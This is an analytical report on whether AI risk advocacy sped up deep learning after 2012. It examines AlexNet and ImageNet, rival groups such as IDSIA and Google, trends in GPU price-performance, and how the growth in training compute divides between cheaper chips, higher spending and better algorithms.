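# Whether deep learning progress after 2012 would have come just as fast without AI risk advocacy

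## What is being compared?

In deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's leading AI systems, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It became the main approach to AI after 2012, when a deep learning system won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Three of the companies that later led the field, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had founders or early funders who believed that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Some critics, many of them from the same circles, conclude that these people sped up the development of the technology they feared. Others reply that cheaper chips, open research and the budgets of large technology companies would have produced much the same systems at about the same time. Estimates of how much sooner the systems arrived because of these people range from days to years.

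The answer determines how much acceleration we can attribute to AI risk advocates' early field-building, meaning their work recruiting researchers and setting up and funding organisations. That work should be judged by its other effects if it sped up progress by only weeks, but the lost time should also be counted if the difference was years.

### The technology in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. In training, an algorithm feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions or billions of times. For a language model, the kind of network behind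 ChatGPT, an example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word.

Almost all of this is multiplication and addition that a machine can do in parallel. Graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed for video games, are very good at that. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training one model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per word-fragment of training text, so doubling both the network and the text quadruples the compute. How much compute a developer can afford depends on the budget and on price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets a developer reach the same result with less compute.

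Scaling means improving models by making them larger and training them on more data with more compute. Researchers found that a model's error falls along a fairly smooth curve as these quantities grow, and they call a formula for such a curve a scaling law. Once developers trusted the curve, they could buy some progress by spending more on scaling, which is why much of the argument is about who was willing to pay, and when. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains models that are among the most capable of their time.

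Several of these labs say that their goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions vary. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, quote OpenAI's, which is autonomous systems that outdo humans at most economically valuable work. Many people have both wanted to build AGI and feared it, so "AGI enthusiasm" here means wanting to build it, with or without the fear.

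### Who made up the AI risk movement

The AI risk movement is the loose set of people and organisations who, from about 2000, warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and did or funded work to prevent one. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the movement's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute wrote on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to Campos and Schiff, it at first wanted to speed up AGI, then turned to countering AGI's dangers in 2005. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

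Also in 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had three salaried research staff besides Bostrom in its early years and focused heavily on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main topic only around 2011, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide public. The institute peaked at about 40 staff just before the pandemic and closed in April 2024.

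Money came from a handful of people, above all Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's reading of the Singularity Institute's tax filings, lists three gifts for 2007 totaling $323,000, including $125,000 from Thiel. Support broadened after 2014. The physicist Max Tegmark and others started the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk gave $10 million. Effective altruists, who try to work out where donations and careers do the most good, took up AI risk in growing numbers. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to them that spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI risk a focus in 2016 and had granted about $330 million for it by 2023.

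No single data series covers the whole period, so the movement's size has to be estimated from separate sources. For 2011, there are notes from interviews with the Singularity Institute's staff by Karnofsky (2011), who was then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, adds up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked on existential risk from AI. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* totals later grants, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates staff in full-time equivalents.

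| Year | What the count covers | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Singularity Institute, yearly expenses | about $0.5 million | Karnofsky |
| 2014 | MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, almost the whole field | $1.75 million | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | More than 50 organisations | about $6.6 million | AI Impacts |
| 2022 | Staff, technical and other | about 400 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
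| 2024 | Grants | about $111 million | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2025 | Staff, technical and other | about 1,100 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

The later rows are uncertain. For 2024, the grant count credits Open Philanthropy with $63.6 million, but the foundation's own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published under the name Coefficient Giving, reports commitments of $168 million that year for technical safety, security and field-building. Some of that gap is probably due to differences in what each figure includes. The staff figures are too low for some organizations and too high for others. The list puts the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 10 people, but a researcher there replied that 18 was closer. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed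 there worked on relevant topics. The 2025 total also includes government bodies such as the European AI Office, which hardly belong to the movement.

The figures in the early rows are more reliable, and they matter more because DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. The movement was tiny in those years. Thiel alone supplied $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the Singularity Institute took in over the year before Karnofsky's interview, and Karnofsky told its staff that the people best placed to judge their arguments were more or less ignoring them. AI Impacts gives a provisional figure of about $5 billion for equity deals with AI startups in 2016, more than 700 times what the movement spent on safety that year. If the movement sped AI up much, it did so through small actions with large effects, such as an introduction, an idea that caught on, or a rich donor's change of mind.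 Safety budgets are a poor measure of those effects. Farquhar's count also leaves out the money that the movement's donors put into AI companies themselves, which is the most disputed channel.

### Three worlds without it

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant. The grant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if she had not done the work. If ten other teams were after the same result, that difference may be small. Campos and Schiff then discuss a real dispute over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI in 2017. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or raised its next round slightly earlier, and that the grant gained some influence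 over safety.

The same reasoning applies to the movement as a whole, but "without the movement" can describe at least three different worlds.

- **Without the warnings.** Nobody in these circles argues that AI could be catastrophic. Their AGI enthusiasm stays as it was.
- **Without the network.** Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the readers, donors and organisers around them play no part at all, neither as worriers nor as enthusiasts.
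- **Without the labs.** The people write, meet and give as they did, but they neither found nor fund an AI company.

The effect on DeepMind depends on whether we remove the warnings, the network or the labs. Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Thiel, who became its first investor. If only the warnings were removed, that introduction could well still have happened. The Singularity Institute would have kept its original purpose of building AGI, and the Singularity Summit, a conference it started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, drew people excited about AI as much as people afraid of it. If the network were removed, the founders would have needed another route to another investor, and the delay would be however long that search took. If the labs were removed, DeepMind would not exist, and the question would be how soon Google or somebody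 else would have done its work.

Removing the warnings about AI risk affects OpenAI differently, because it takes away a motive for founding it as well as some contacts. OpenAI's founders gave the safe and beneficial development of AGI as a reason for starting it. Anthropic depends on OpenAI having existed in any of these scenarios, because former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021.

It is easy to slide from one world to another in the middle of an argument. Suppose that the labs sped AI up by two years, and that the movement helped to found them. It doesn't follow that the movement sped AI up by two years, because enthusiasts might have founded similar labs anyway. If the chance of that was three in four, the expected speed-up from the movement is a quarter of two years, or six months. (The numbers are invented; the step of multiplying by the chance that nobody else would have acted is the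 part that people tend to skip.)

The world without the warnings removes AI risk advocacy, meaning the movement's writing, conferences, networking, grants and career advice, as distinct from enthusiasm for building AI. This makes it the closest match to the report's question. It is also an odd world to picture, because people outside the movement were worried about AI too. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about the control of superhuman machines in the 1960s, and the computer scientist Bill Joy published a famous warning in *Wired* in April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute was founded. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in 2004, and according to Timelines Wiki, MIRI later judged that he had apparently reached his views independently. Enthusiasm for AI also predated the institute. The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level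 machines in 1988, and Kurzweil was predicting superhuman ones by 1999. Removing the movement would therefore leave much of both the worry and the enthusiasm in place.

### What "just as fast" can mean

Speed-up means how much earlier a given level of AI arrived than it would have without AI risk advocacy. The level can be measured by training compute (when someone first trained a model with a given number of operations), capability (when a model could first write a passable essay) or investment (when yearly spending first passed a given sum). The speed-up may differ between these measures.

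A hypothetical example shows how much the delays in investment, compute and capability can differ. Suppose that in the counterfactual the largest training run always costs half as much as it did in reality, and nothing else changes. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* every year and is lower by a factor *k* in the counterfactual, it is delayed by log *k* / log *g* years. If spending triples each year, halving it delays any given level of investment by log 2 / log 3 years, or about seven and a half months. If chips also get cheaper, so that compute grows fourfold each year, a given amount of compute arrives six months late. If better methods also triple what each operation achieves every year, effective compute grows twelvefold, and a given capability arrives only a little over three months late. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore appear to disagree about the speed-up by a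 factor of about two, if one reports the investment figure and the other reports the capability figure.

The calculation assumes that the counterfactual world falls behind once and then grows at the same rate. If the missing people had also raised the rate of growth, the gap would widen every year. It could instead shrink because of what forecasters call a hardware overhang, in which cheap computing power builds up unused and latecomers who discover scaling can buy their way to larger models faster than the pioneers did. A two-year gap in 2020 might then shrink to a few months by 2026, so an estimate of the speed-up needs a date as well as a measure.

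### What could count as evidence

Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from trends that began before the movement had any influence. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* reports that US National Science Foundation funding for the category that includes AI grew fairly evenly, at about 9% a year over 21 years. That growth started in the 1990s and can be explained without Yudkowsky. But extending such a trend forward assumes the point in dispute, which is that people would have made each later spending decision without the movement. Smooth totals are also weak evidence about single large investments, and public grants to universities did not pay for the largest training runs.

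Founders' records, such as emails, interviews and tax filings, give more direct evidence about individual decisions. They can show who introduced whom and who paid. They are weaker evidence of what those people would have done otherwise, which the people themselves may not have known. Memoirs may also be biased, because the people who write them have a stake in having mattered. Sandberg warns that his own history "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Notes from the time, like Karnofsky's, are less prone to this bias, although the staff he interviewed were describing their work to a possible source of donations.

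Rival organisations offer a comparison group. If a company with no ties to the movement was building similar systems on a similar schedule, that suggests the movement's labs were replaceable. But rivals read the labs' papers, hired their staff and reacted to their products. Timelines Wiki describes an "arms race" among Microsoft, Google and others in 2023 and names ChatGPT as its likely trigger, so what those companies did afterwards is poor evidence of what they would have done unprompted. The labs had much less influence on rivals before about 2015, but the systems rivals were building then were less like the models that people now care about.

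Multiple discovery is when several people independently make the same finding at about the same time. It is the strongest evidence that a result did not depend on any one person, and Alice's ten rival teams are a clear example. This evidence is more useful for ideas than for expensive projects. If a second team finds the same method, that shows the method was within reach, but not that anyone else would have spent millions of dollars on a large model to test its limits.

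## Did the 2012 breakthrough depend on people worried about AI?

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, worked with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, to build AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. They needed a very large set of labelled images, graphics processors that could run general computations, and methods that a few researchers had kept working on while most of the field ignored neural networks. If AI risk advocates contributed to any of these, they helped start the boom.

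### The pictures

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, began working on the dataset that became ImageNet around the time she arrived at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student, she had collected about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and found that programs did better with larger and more varied sets of examples. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, she then became obsessed with a vision scientist's estimate that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist in the next office, told her about WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, and Li took her categories from its nouns. Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*, attributes their friendship to a shared interest in how people store and retrieve knowledge.

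Labelling the pictures nearly ended the project. In *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng (2017) describe 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures in each, and three people checking every picture. At two pictures a second, that would take one person 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. Li's team started with undergraduates, then switched to Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted the pictures.

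Fei-Fei Li later wrote that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances". Deng (2009), the paper that introduced ImageNet, lists its funding. Kai Li, a senior Princeton computer scientist who backed the project, had a US National Science Foundation grant and money from Yahoo!, Google, Intel and Microsoft. Fei-Fei Li had grants from Microsoft and Google, and two of the students had fellowships.

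### The network

Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, and for much of that time they were out of fashion. In 2004 he became director of a new programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is funded by Canadian governments and private donors. Its members included Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The programme's funding was modest, but it brought together people whose work other researchers often dismissed. Even around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group because it used neural networks, according to the prologue added to the 2017 reprint of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

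AlexNet drew heavily on the work of Hinton's and LeCun's groups. It was a convolutional network, a design that LeCun had developed about 20 years earlier to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so it can detect an edge or a patch of colour wherever it appears. AlexNet had five layers of this kind and three more that combined their outputs to choose among 1,000 labels. It had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as a document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998.

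Training such a large network took some tricks. Each unit output its input if that was positive and zero otherwise, a rule that Hinton's group had tried before. On a smaller task, a network with these units reached a given error in a sixth of the training steps needed by a network with an older type of unit. To stop the large network from memorising its examples, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers each time it processed a picture.

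The AlexNet project began in 2011. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history whose text Hinton reviewed, credits Sutskever with the idea. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and he persuaded Krizhevsky, who had already written fast code for graphics processors, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for gamers. One run of about 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures took five to six days. He spent most of a year adjusting the network and retraining it.

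The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test pictures whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto team scored 15.3% and the runner-up 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the guesses of seven networks, two of which were also trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. But Krizhevsky and colleagues report 18.2% for a single network trained without the extra pictures, so a single run on the two cards would have won easily.

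### Searching for the movement

There is no sign that the AI risk movement funded any of this work. Technology companies, a government agency and fellowships paid for ImageNet. The Toronto project's funding is less well documented, because Krizhevsky and colleagues name no funder in their paper. But the project ran on two gaming cards in a family home, so it needed little money beyond the students' living costs. The movement also had little money to give at the time.

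Two of AlexNet's three creators became known for their worries about AI years after the 2012 contest. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Neither Hsu nor Understanding AI mentions any such concern in describing how AlexNet came about. The closest personal link is to a rival laboratory. Shane Legg, who already took the dangers of AI seriously and went on to co-found DeepMind, earned his doctorate in 2008 at IDSIA, a Swiss institute in Lugano that later built networks much like AlexNet. But Legg worked there on the mathematical theory of intelligence, under a different supervisor.

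Influence through ideas is the hardest to rule out, since a conversation can matter even if no one writes it down. But the motives on record don't suggest such influence. Li wanted machines to see as people do. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opened his company's graphics processors to general programming in 2006, hoping scientists would use them for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Sutskever had a technical hunch about data. Karnofsky noted in 2011 that experts were mostly ignoring the movement's arguments.

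It therefore seems very likely that the breakthrough did not depend on the movement. AlexNet would have won in October 2012 without the warnings, the network of people around them or the labs those people founded.

### The rivals

Even if the movement influenced the Toronto researchers in some unrecorded way, that would matter little if someone else was about to do the same thing, and several groups were close.

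Programmers had been training convolutional networks on graphics processors since 2006. Raschka, in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, lists examples from 2006, 2009 and 2010. At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks up to 70 times faster on one graphics card than on an ordinary dual-core processor. They cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had, from several weeks to about a day. Two US military research funders, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, paid for the work. The network learned from small, unlabelled pieces of images, and the researchers measured how fast it trained but not how well it could recognize objects.

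The group at IDSIA did test that, and came closest to AlexNet. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described convolutional networks trained on graphics processors, with error rates of 0.35% on handwritten digits, 2.53% on NORB (photographs of objects) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories). A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported networks that matched human performance on digits and traffic signs.

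They also won contests. *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, a page by the group's leader, Jürgen Schmidhuber, lists four: Chinese handwriting in May 2011, traffic signs that August, image segmentation in March 2012 and the detection of dividing cells in September 2012. (Hsu puts all four in 2011.) Schmidhuber has long disputed who deserves the credit for deep learning, so his later pages need some caution. But he was already advertising the group's wins in a notice from March 2012, before AlexNet existed (Schmidhuber, 2012). The Toronto team knew of this work, since they cite both papers and call their own design somewhat similar. AlexNet and the Swiss networks are therefore not a clean case of multiple discovery, though they do show that a second laboratory had most of the parts.

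A Google team that included Andrew Ng, one of the Stanford authors, took a third approach. In June 2012 it presented a network trained on 16,000 processor cores. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from that week, attributes the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem". The team had tested the network on ImageNet pictures, where it beat earlier results by a wide margin.

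Speech recognition had moved even earlier. Hinton's group got good results on a small benchmark in 2009, using Nvidia's cards, and Hinton told a conference that year that everyone there should buy some. Larger trials followed at Microsoft, Google and IBM. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, compare deep networks with the best systems of the older, statistical kind on five tasks:

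| Task | Company | Hours of training speech | Error, older method | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | Microsoft | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences wrong) | Microsoft | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google Voice Input | Google | 5,870 (older method: far more) | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube | Google | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| English broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |

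The gains range from slight to very large. On Switchboard, the older method needed 2,000 hours of speech and several extra processing steps to reach an 18.6% error rate, about what the deep network achieved with 309 hours. Three large companies had their own reasons to invest in deep learning before anyone had heard of AlexNet. They might not have had those reasons without Hinton, since several Toronto students co-wrote the paper, and one of them, Navdeep Jaitly, was the lead author of the work on Google Voice Input. But even if Hinton was essential, the companies' reasons did not depend on the AI risk movement, because he would still have been there without it.

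### How long ImageNet would have waited

The other contestants would have taken years to catch up with AlexNet if they had kept using features designed by hand. On the test pictures from 2010, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in that year's contest to 25.7% in a paper published in 2011. AlexNet's error rate on the same pictures was 17.0%. At 2.5 points a year, the older methods would have needed another three and a half years to match that. Their progress may also have been slowing, since the runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, but that comparison is rough because the 2012 contest used different pictures.

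A neural network from another laboratory would probably have arrived sooner. The Swiss group had fast code and often entered contests, while Google had far more hardware and was already working with ImageNet. A reasonable guess is that one of them, or somebody who had read their papers, would have won the ImageNet contest in 2013 or 2014, a delay of one or two years.

A delay of only a few months is harder to argue for. Nobody entered a deep network in the contest in 2010 or 2011, although the pictures were public and the graphics cards were on sale. Understanding AI reports that Li had begun to wonder whether her dataset was too much for most algorithms. Krizhevsky started with working code and still needed most of a year. His network did not fit on a single 3-gigabyte card, so he had to split it across two. The Swiss group would have had to solve similar problems.

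Hardware would have kept improving during a delay, which would have made up some of the lost time. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve with faster graphics processors and bigger datasets alone, so a team starting in 2014 could have trained a larger network than AlexNet on its first attempt. The speech results would also have kept companies interested. A two-year delay on ImageNet therefore might not have left the field two years behind by, say, 2018.

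### From one contest to a decade

Later progress in computer vision did not depend on the movement either. Researchers in the field switched to deep networks within a year or two, and Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu put them to use. Li and Deng count 35 entries in the 2010 contest and 172 in 2016, and the best error rate fell from 28% to about 3% over the contest's life. Any estimate of how fast deep learning would have progressed without AI risk advocacy has to take this rapid growth as its starting point.

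Image recognition was unusually easy for newcomers to join. The data were free, everyone could see the scores, and a student could prove most experts wrong with two graphics cards and without asking anyone's permission. Later language models cost millions of dollars to train, so someone with a large budget had to believe in them beforehand. We can't tell from AlexNet's history who would have held that belief, or when, in a world without AI risk advocates. AlexNet's creators were also soon within the movement's reach. Google bought their small company within months, and Sutskever left Google less than three years later to help start OpenAI.

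## How far do cheaper chips explain the progress?

A training run that only a believer in AI would fund one year can be a routine expense a few years later, once the same computation costs a tenth as much. If cheaper chips explain most of the growth of AI models after 2012, the AI risk movement had little room to speed it up. But if they explain only a small part, the rest required decisions to spend more, and the movement may have influenced some of them.

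### Who paid for better chips

Video games created the market for GPUs. Drawing a three-dimensional scene means repeating the same short calculation for millions of points, dozens of times a second, so designers packed each chip with many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. Gamers paid for faster cards year after year. At first the units were specialised, some for shapes and some for the colour of each pixel. In 2006, Nvidia switched to identical cores that could handle a wider range of operations (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Programmers could use those cores through Nvidia's CUDA software.

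Scientists were among the next customers. In 2008 Nvidia added hardware for 64-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for physics simulations and far more precise than neural networks need. By June 2025 the world's five fastest supercomputers all used GPUs. Cryptocurrency miners also bought graphics cards in bulk, because mining some currencies means repeating one calculation as fast as possible.

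These customers' demand for chips didn't depend on their views about AI. Nvidia began designing chips for AI after AlexNet. In 2016 it added hardware for 16-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers. But Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already using deep networks by then, and OpenAI was at most a year old when the 2016 chips came out. AI risk advocacy probably had little to do with either design.

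### How fast computing got cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware, compared 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every 2.46 years. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known models, it doubled every 2.07 years, but that sample is small, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI trusts the slower trend more, because the faster one may partly reflect laboratories moving to better GPUs over time.

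Newer data give almost the same result. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar rose by 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.0 years, and by 31.3% a year for 32-bit arithmetic, doubling about every 2.5 years. Raw 16-bit speed rose faster, by 62.3% a year, but launch prices also rose, by 14.8% a year. Jensen Huang has spoken of a 25-fold improvement every five years, which would be more than 600-fold in a decade. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such figures exaggerate the progress by comparing chips at different levels of precision.

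The trend is also much older than AI risk advocacy. Epoch AI cites an estimate by AI Impacts that the price-performance of ordinary processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which is close to the rate for GPUs. This is the trend we can most safely assume would have continued without the advocacy.

### Splitting up the growth in compute

A doubling every 2.07 years comes to about a 28-fold increase in ten years, and training compute grew far more. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That is a 45-million-fold increase in ten and a half years, or 5.4-fold a year.

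These two models are fairly typical of the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. For models that were among the ten largest of their time, it found growth of 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to about 4.2-fold after 2018. Its more recent estimate for frontier language models is about fivefold a year since 2020.

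The causes of this growth multiply together, so they are easier to compare as doublings. Growth of 45 million-fold is 25.4 doublings, and cheaper chips account for 5.1 of them at the 2.07-year rate. AlexNet trained for five to six days, so even if GPT-4 trained for six months, which is a generous guess, the longer run accounts for only another 5.0. Developers can also use more of each chip's capacity. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023) assumes that chips reach 35% of their theoretical top speed during training, so perfect use would gain less than a factor of three. The rest of the growth has to come from buying more hardware.

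| Source of growth, AlexNet to GPT-4 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 33 | 5.1 |
| Longer run | at most 33 | at most 5.0 |
| Better use of each chip | at most 3 | at most 1.5 |
| More money spent on hardware | at least 14,000 | at least 13.8 |
| Total | 45 million | 25.4 |

A longer run also costs money, because it ties up chips that could be used for something else. If we count that as spending, spending explains roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the doublings and cheaper chips about one-fifth. Epoch AI's 2023 analysis of 124 systems gives a similar split for 2009 to 2022. Compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, with cheaper GPUs accounting for 0.12 and spending for most of the rest.

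*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the value the chips lost while in use, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. Dividing the $40 million by all the growth that cheaper chips don't explain gives about $30 for AlexNet, which is probably too high for a week on a home computer with two gaming cards, but not absurd.

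Spending seems to have mattered somewhat less in the later years. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, so spending accounts for about 60% of the doublings in compute. Tensor Cores and better use of the chips probably explain much of the difference. The estimate is uncertain because Google trained many of these models on chips that it doesn't sell, and Cottier and colleagues had to guess what those chips cost to make. Without those models, costs grew about threefold a year, and spending's share rises to about three-quarters.

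Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. The increase in the number of chips contributed the most, about 40%. Some of the gain in chip speed also came from higher spending, since faster chips cost more.

The slowdown around 2018 may show when spending decisions became difficult. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had until then run experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could grow quickly without much new equipment. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters. If that is right, the first 14 doublings after AlexNet required little more than existing research budgets, while the last 11 required somebody to approve unusually large purchases. AI risk advocacy could have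 mattered most in those last 11, but they are only an upper limit on its influence through spending, since companies had plenty of other reasons to buy hardware.

### Better methods

Better algorithms also cut costs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study that retrained well-known image networks and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Chips became about ten times cheaper per operation over the same period, so repeating AlexNet's result cost more than 400 times less.

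Ho and colleagues measured the same effect in language models, using results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error, *L*, from its number of weights, *N*, and the amount of training text, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Ho and colleagues then represented better methods as a multiplier on *N* and *D* that increases every year, so a new model performs like a larger old one trained on more text. They estimated the multiplier by fitting the formula to the data, and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every eight to nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

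From 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold saving, compared with about 20-fold from cheaper chips. Even so, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more data, because training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. They are cautious about the 22,000-fold figure because no pair of models in their data shows a saving nearly that large, and because bigger models and newer methods tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

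In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most of these improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer used in current language models, reduced compute 7.9-fold at small scale. Multiplying the individual savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction.

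The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models got larger. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text account for 88% of that reduction, measured in doublings. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total reduction was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would give. The large-scale figures are uncertain because the biggest network in these experiments had only 29 million weights, fewer than AlexNet.

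If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers had to spend heavily to get the full benefit of better methods, so those gains did not simply come with time, as cheaper chips did. With smaller budgets, developers would have gained less from the same inventions and might have been slower to notice which ones mattered, since the Transformer looks much less impressive in a small test.

### A buyer with a tenth of the money

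Suppose that without the movement, nobody would have paid more than a tenth of what a training run cost. The same run would have had to wait until the price of its result fell tenfold, which takes 3.32 halvings. If only chips improved, halving the price every 2.07 years, the wait would be about 6.9 years. If better methods also halved the compute needed every eight and a half months, the price would halve 1.9 times a year and the wait would be about 1.8 years.

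This result depends mostly on the assumption about methods. Using Epoch AI's slower trend for chips lengthens the 1.8 years by less than a month, while leaving out the better methods adds five years.

| Assumed progress in methods | Wait for a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years |
| 20-fold in ten years (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 3.6 years |
| 2.1-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large scale) | 2.1 years |
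| Compute needed halves every 8.5 months (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8 years |

The shorter waits also depend on new methods appearing on schedule and improving on those used in the original run. Take GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2020. The Transformer couldn't help a buyer with a tenth of the training budget catch up, because GPT-3 already used it. By the spring of 2022, chips were about 1.9 times cheaper per operation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the better rule for dividing compute, which DeepMind published that March, cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. They estimate that "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each word, cut it by a factor of about two. If these savings multiply, the total is about 14-fold, more than the tenfold needed, and the buyer could have matched GPT-3 in under two years.

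Without DeepMind's rule, though, the same buyer would have had to wait until about early 2025 for chips to make up the difference. DeepMind is one of the labs that might not have existed without the movement. Another lab could have found the rule, but perhaps later.

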